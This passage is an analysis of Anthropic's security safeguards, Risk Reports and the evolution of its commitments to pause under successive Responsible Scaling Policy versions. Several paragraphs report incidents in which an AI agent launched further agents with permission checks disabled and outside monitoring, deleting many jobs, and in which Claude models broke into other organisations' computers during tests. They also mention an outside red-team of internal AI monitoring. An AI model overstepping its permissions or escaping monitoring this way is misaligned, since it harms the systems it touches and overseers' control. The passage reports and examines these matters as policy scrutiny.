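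Anthropic also disclosed that it had "de-emphasized" the slower classifiers used to detect jailbreaks after the fact, because it had not found the results useful enough. In 2025 it had cited this monitoring under three of the seven criteria of the Deployment Standard. The change may have been sensible, but outsiders learned of it only when Anthropic chose to report it.

The next Risk Report came out in August 2026. According to the security blog ai.rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic again listed ten controls but redacted its caveats on six of them, without identifying which six. The redactions are understandable because the caveats could help attackers, but readers can't tell how serious the limitations of most of the controls are.

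Anthropic expected the weights to become harder to protect. It was adding computing sites with uneven security, and more capable models would strengthen attackers faster than defenders. Its other safeguards also give people who can no longer misuse Claude through the normal service more reason to steal the weights.

The August report also disclosed a serious failure on the deployment side. The classifiers did not run on traffic from Anthropic's human feedback contractors from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed the classifiers, until April 2026. The Next Web reported that roughly 50,000 people had this access, and only the outside vendors had vetted them. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the stored conversations and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

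This failure is good evidence that outsiders can tell little about whether Anthropic met the standard. In February 2026, while the classifiers were still off for contractors, Anthropic published a list of who was exempt from them. The list included a life sciences company with up to 10,000 exemptions, government users with security clearances, and a few hundred others, but not the 50,000 contractors. Anthropic itself had not noticed the gap, so even an honest and detailed account from the company could be badly wrong.

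Two other incidents bear more directly on security. In April 2026, contractors used a flaw in a data platform to get a key to several models, including the then unreleased Mythos Preview, which remained accessible for about two weeks. They did not get the weights, and Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of finding out. In the other incident, an employee's AI agent started further agents with their permission checks switched off, on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic's automated monitoring did not cover these agents, and the company found out only because one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic has since added blocks that would very likely have prevented the bypass, but its monitoring still does not cover all use of sensitive clusters.

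Outside reviewers have seen some of Anthropic's confidential material. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to non-public information when it examined the February report's section on automated research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI use and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August 2026, announced plans for METR to review incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. These reviews concern how Anthropic's models behave and how the company monitors them, and none examines whether a thief could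 steal the weights.

Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of any Risk Report. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust did not request one for the August report, and he thought it should at least do so next time. He was otherwise fairly positive, because Anthropic had disclosed alarming things that it did not have to. But he made this conditional on the company not leaving out the worst of them.

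Anthropic now sets its security goals in a public Frontier Safety Roadmap. Employees, the board and the Trust get an unredacted version. By July 2027, Anthropic aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of improvements to its internal systems. It also planned to test what working on isolated networks would be like, a step that egress limits were meant to prepare for. In May 2026 it postponed that test to September and doubted that such networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built a prototype, though without matching physical security, and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

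In the roadmap, Anthropic also plans to "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections and says they will remain at least as rigorous as they are today. That part of the text is dated February 2026, so the baseline is the protections as they stood after Anthropic had cut back its offline monitoring. Anthropic adds that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers", which is reasonable because attackers improve, and says it will keep adapting its defences to new methods of attack. But the 2025 standard required Anthropic to be highly protected against most attackers. In the roadmap, Anthropic only hopes and expects to keep meeting that goal, and its firm promise covers just the rigour of the protections.

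## What would have happened if security had not been ready, and what did Anthropic's leaders say about pausing?

If Anthropic's security had fallen short of ASL-3 in May 2025, its own rules would have required it to find an equally strong stopgap or delete the weights of Claude Opus 4. It would also have had to stop training any model at least as capable until it met the standard. Anthropic dropped that requirement in February 2026. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that it had never been a good idea for an AI company to commit to pausing on its own.

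### Version 1.0: stop short of the danger level

In the first version of the policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause scaling, delay new models, or both, "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the safety procedures. The policy counted better algorithms as scaling, as well as more computing power. Anthropic had to have ASL-3 security in place before it trained an ASL-3 model, not just before it released one.

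Stopping a training run at exactly the right point is hard, because tests take time and the model may keep improving between them. Anthropic therefore designed its tests to give a warning before a model became dangerous. It measured this margin in Effective Compute, which combines training computation with improvements in algorithms. It promised to test after every 4x increase in Effective Compute and aimed for the warning to come at one-sixth of the level that worried it. It also planned tests every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools.

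Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of Effective Compute, so a sixfold buffer puts the warning line at 100. In the worst case, Anthropic tests the model at 99 units, just below the warning line, and doesn't test again until 396, four times as much. The second test triggers the warning, and the model would still need about 1.5 times as much Effective Compute to become dangerous. This smallest margin is the buffer divided by the testing interval, or 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5.

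Anthropic wanted this margin so that it could safely continue training while it ran the tests, but the margin wasn't large. Anthropic later estimated that Effective Compute at the frontier had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and early 2024. At that pace, it grows by a factor of 1.5 in about six weeks, though a single training run could take more or less time to grow that much.

The calculation also fails if the buffer is smaller than Anthropic thought. A 4x buffer leaves no margin, and with a 3x buffer a model could become dangerous between two tests. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the 6x buffer, and that its techniques could not predict the buffer with confidence. Some of its tests had left out basic methods for getting a model's best performance, which can make a model look further from danger than it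 is. Anthropic judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal and dropped the fixed buffer in version 2.0 of the policy.

If a warning test triggered and the next level's security was ready, Anthropic would switch it on and continue training. Otherwise it would pause and investigate, and what it did next depended on what it found:

- If the test had been too cautious, Anthropic would write new tests, update the policy and resume training.
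- If the model was close to the next level, Anthropic would not resume until it had defined that level and put its security measures in place.
- If the model had already passed the next level, Anthropic would immediately lock down access to the weights, and senior staff would decide whether to delete them.

Anthropic also promised to manage its "plans and finances" so that it could support a pause, while its partners kept access to existing models. This was sensible, because a company that depends on revenue from its next model will find it much harder to pause. The promise no longer appears in version 2.2, where Anthropic promised only to "set expectations with internal stakeholders" about possible pauses and to prepare procedures for them.

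### Versions 2.0 to 2.2: a stopgap, then deletion

From October 2024, Anthropic had more options if a model needed ASL-3 security that wasn't ready. It could begin with interim measures that gave the same level of assurance as the standard. Anthropic's example was storing the weights in an isolated network built only for that purpose. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve such a measure, and would then share their plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

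If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic would delete the weights, which it expected to be necessary only rarely. Meanwhile, it would monitor any new model in training and pause training once that model reached the same Effective Compute as the one that needed protection. It could resume when it had implemented ASL-3 security and established that this was sufficient for the new model. Read literally, the policy could let Anthropic keep the existing model under interim measures but still require it to pause training of the new one.

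In a footnote, Anthropic said that it could continue training as long as it met the ASL-3 Security Standard, even if it had not met the Deployment Standard. This makes sense because a model can be stolen before it is released, while filters against misuse matter only once people can use it.

If security had been late in May 2025, Opus 4 and all its successors would have been at risk. Anthropic could still have sold Claude 3.7 Sonnet and released Claude Sonnet 4, because it had judged that neither needed ASL-3. If the misuse filters alone had been late, Anthropic could have kept training while it blocked some of Opus 4's answers or sent risky subjects to a weaker model, as long as these measures were as good as the ASL-3 standard.

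Anthropic could also change the standard, as it did eight days before the activation, when it excluded insiders with access to the weights from the threats the standard covered. Karnofsky later gave some evidence of what would have happened otherwise when he wrote that people inside the company disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some thought it should prevent even technically sophisticated employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, which he called "an unrealistic goal for the amount of time we ended up having". Others thought the standard did not cover such employees, and he believed Anthropic probably met that lower standard even without its limits on outgoing data.

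The more demanding reading is close to the old wording, in which Anthropic promised to mitigate "most insider risk". If the old wording did require that much, and Karnofsky is right about the timing, Anthropic would have needed a stopgap or a pause without the footnote change. This is an inference, since Karnofsky didn't connect his remark to the change, but it makes the critics' suspicion about the timing more plausible.

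### How the exceptions grew

In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself one exception to its restrictions. In an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, it might loosen them substantially if AI could help with defence. It would do so only after consulting governments, and would make its case publicly as far as possible.

Ordinary competition did not excuse Anthropic from its security commitments. The company even ruled out counting rival models as part of the background risk when it judged how dangerous its own were, because it reasoned that counting them would lead to a "race to the bottom".

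By version 2.2, the policy had a much broader exception in a footnote. If another developer passed, or was about to pass, a Capability Threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the total risk. It would have to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own systems, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. The footnote came close to accepting the argument that Anthropic had rejected in 2023.

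### Version 3.0: no general promise to pause

Anthropic replaced the whole policy on 24 February 2026 with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic plans to keep up its ASL-3 protections and fund research into much stronger security, but says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations on its own.

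Protection against state attackers is now one of those recommendations. Anthropic says developers will probably need security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", the fourth of five levels in RAND's report, at two thresholds, one for novel chemical and biological weapons and one for automated research. Williams and Freund treat this recommendation as the successor to the old ASL-4 Security Standard in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the research blog of GovAI, a governance institute.

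At the automated-research threshold, Anthropic also recommends protection against malicious insiders with the highest levels of access, including the chief executive. It had excluded these insiders from the threats ASL-3 covers. It plans to log all critical development work and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by insiders, but it doesn't promise to meet the recommendation.

The recommended precautions for the threshold that replaced CBRN-3 are against "opportunistic theft of model weights", which seems closer to the old ASL-2 standard than to ASL-3. The recommendation may be stricter than it sounds, because developers would also have to make a strong case that theft wouldn't make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

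The table compares the rules on pausing.

| Version | If security is not ready | What can change this |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Pause training when a warning test triggers | An extreme emergency, after consulting governments |
| 2.0 to 2.2 | Use an equivalent stopgap or delete the weights, and train nothing as capable | A rival that reaches a threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0 onwards | No general duty to pause | A clear lead for Anthropic, or strong safeguards at all its close rivals |

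*The conditions in the last row create a duty to delay. Those in the first two rows relax one.*

Both conditions in the last row concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic first defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk or it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until it contains the risk at least as well as they do.

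Anthropic makes no such promise if a rival is close behind and has weak safeguards, a situation it considers likely enough to prepare for. If it goes ahead largely because other companies' models pose a risk anyway, it must explain this in a Risk Report, and the board and the Trust must both approve the report.

Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards, which it could weaken if competitors didn't keep up. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. They also find it unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it could not meet its remaining unconditional commitments. Version 2.2 settled what the company had to do if ASL-3 security failed, but version 3.0 does not.

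### Why did Anthropic drop the promise?

According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 gives the leadership's view of the change. In it, Anthropic cites the difficulty of proving that a model is dangerous, a political climate hostile to regulation, and future requirements that it might be unable to meet alone. Its main example of such a requirement is security. RAND considers its highest security level, SL5, "currently not possible" and likely to require help from the national security community.

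Anthropic also wrote that it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Avoiding this is a good reason to be open about a promise it no longer expected to keep. Critics accused Anthropic of doing something similar to ASL-3 in May 2025.

Karnofsky wrote in his own name, as an adviser who reports to the Responsible Scaling Officer. He had helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, and he says a voluntary pause was never one of the idea's core goals. He began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, three months before Anthropic first applied ASL-3, while the company was still preparing to meet the old rules.

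His security argument is about the next level up. He reports that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability that models would cross the thresholds for state-proof security within two years. He saw no plausible way to have such security by then without pausing development, "potentially for years", or restricting models so heavily that the effect would be similar. He didn't think either would be good for Anthropic to do alone.

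He also thought the threat of a pause had begun to distort the company's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced Anthropic to slow down or stop, which created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't believe the company made any unreasonable calls as a result.

This is a serious problem with the old rules, and Anthropic may well write more honest risk assessments if it no longer has to stop when it finds danger. But the pressure came from letting the company decide whether its own pause rule applied. Anthropic could instead have kept the rule and given that decision to someone outside the company.

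Karnofsky also made a more general argument against pausing, based on safety as a whole. He thought that if Anthropic stopped alone and tried to raise the alarm in the current climate, it would "look deluded and over-alarmist" and its competitors would benefit. He also thought a company is more credible when it proposes that everyone stop if it is winning the race. He could imagine circumstances in which Anthropic should pause alone, and has a private document describing them, but he couldn't define them well enough to turn them into a commitment. He doubts that any leading AI company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this.

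### Was it a broken promise?

A commenter on Karnofsky's post said the change meaningfully broke a promise. Anthropic employees had told the commenter more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company even if it later wanted to back out. Some had also said that Anthropic was ready to pause if it could not withstand state-backed hackers. The commenter had thought that level of security was unachievable and had expected Anthropic to change the standard before it had to meet it. These are one person's recollections of private conversations, but Karnofsky concedes that it was easy to get this impression and that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

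Karnofsky describes the old commitments to pause as "implied". That is hard to reconcile with version 1.0, in which Anthropic wrote "we commit to pause" in bold type and called its ASL-3 requirements "difficult, binding constraints". Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy, but a reader in 2023 had good reason to think that competition alone would not release it from the promise. Karnofsky's description fits versions 2.0 to 2.2 better because of the footnote about competitors, though few readers would have guessed how important that footnote was.

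Williams and Freund worry most that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They don't expect a Risk Report admitting high risk to draw the public scrutiny, and perhaps government action, that breaking a promise to pause would have brought. They also fear that other companies will weaken their own policies without publishing more in return. But they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they concluded that being honest about this is better than leaving in place a promise the company won't honor.

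That conclusion is reasonable for state-proof security, if Karnofsky is right that Anthropic could not have achieved it in time. It is weaker for ASL-3, where the old policy seems to have worked without a pause. Karnofsky credits that policy with a company-wide "concerted effort" on security. He thinks most of the pressure came from the embarrassment of missing a public goal, and he expects the new goals to create similar pressure. But he accepts that embarrassment is a weaker incentive than having to stop training new models.

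### What has changed since?

On 2 April 2026, in version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, and said this was also true under version 3.0. It added that it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even where it had not committed to do so. This counters the reading of version 3.0 as a decision never to pause alone, but it leaves the choice entirely to Anthropic.

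Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, keeps that wording and the two conditions for a delay, but Anthropic has changed what counts as "highly capable". A model now qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if automated research appears to have doubled the pace of AI progress. The second test isn't met if AI tools only offset a slowdown from other causes, however large. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", which makes it harder to tell when either duty to delay would begin.
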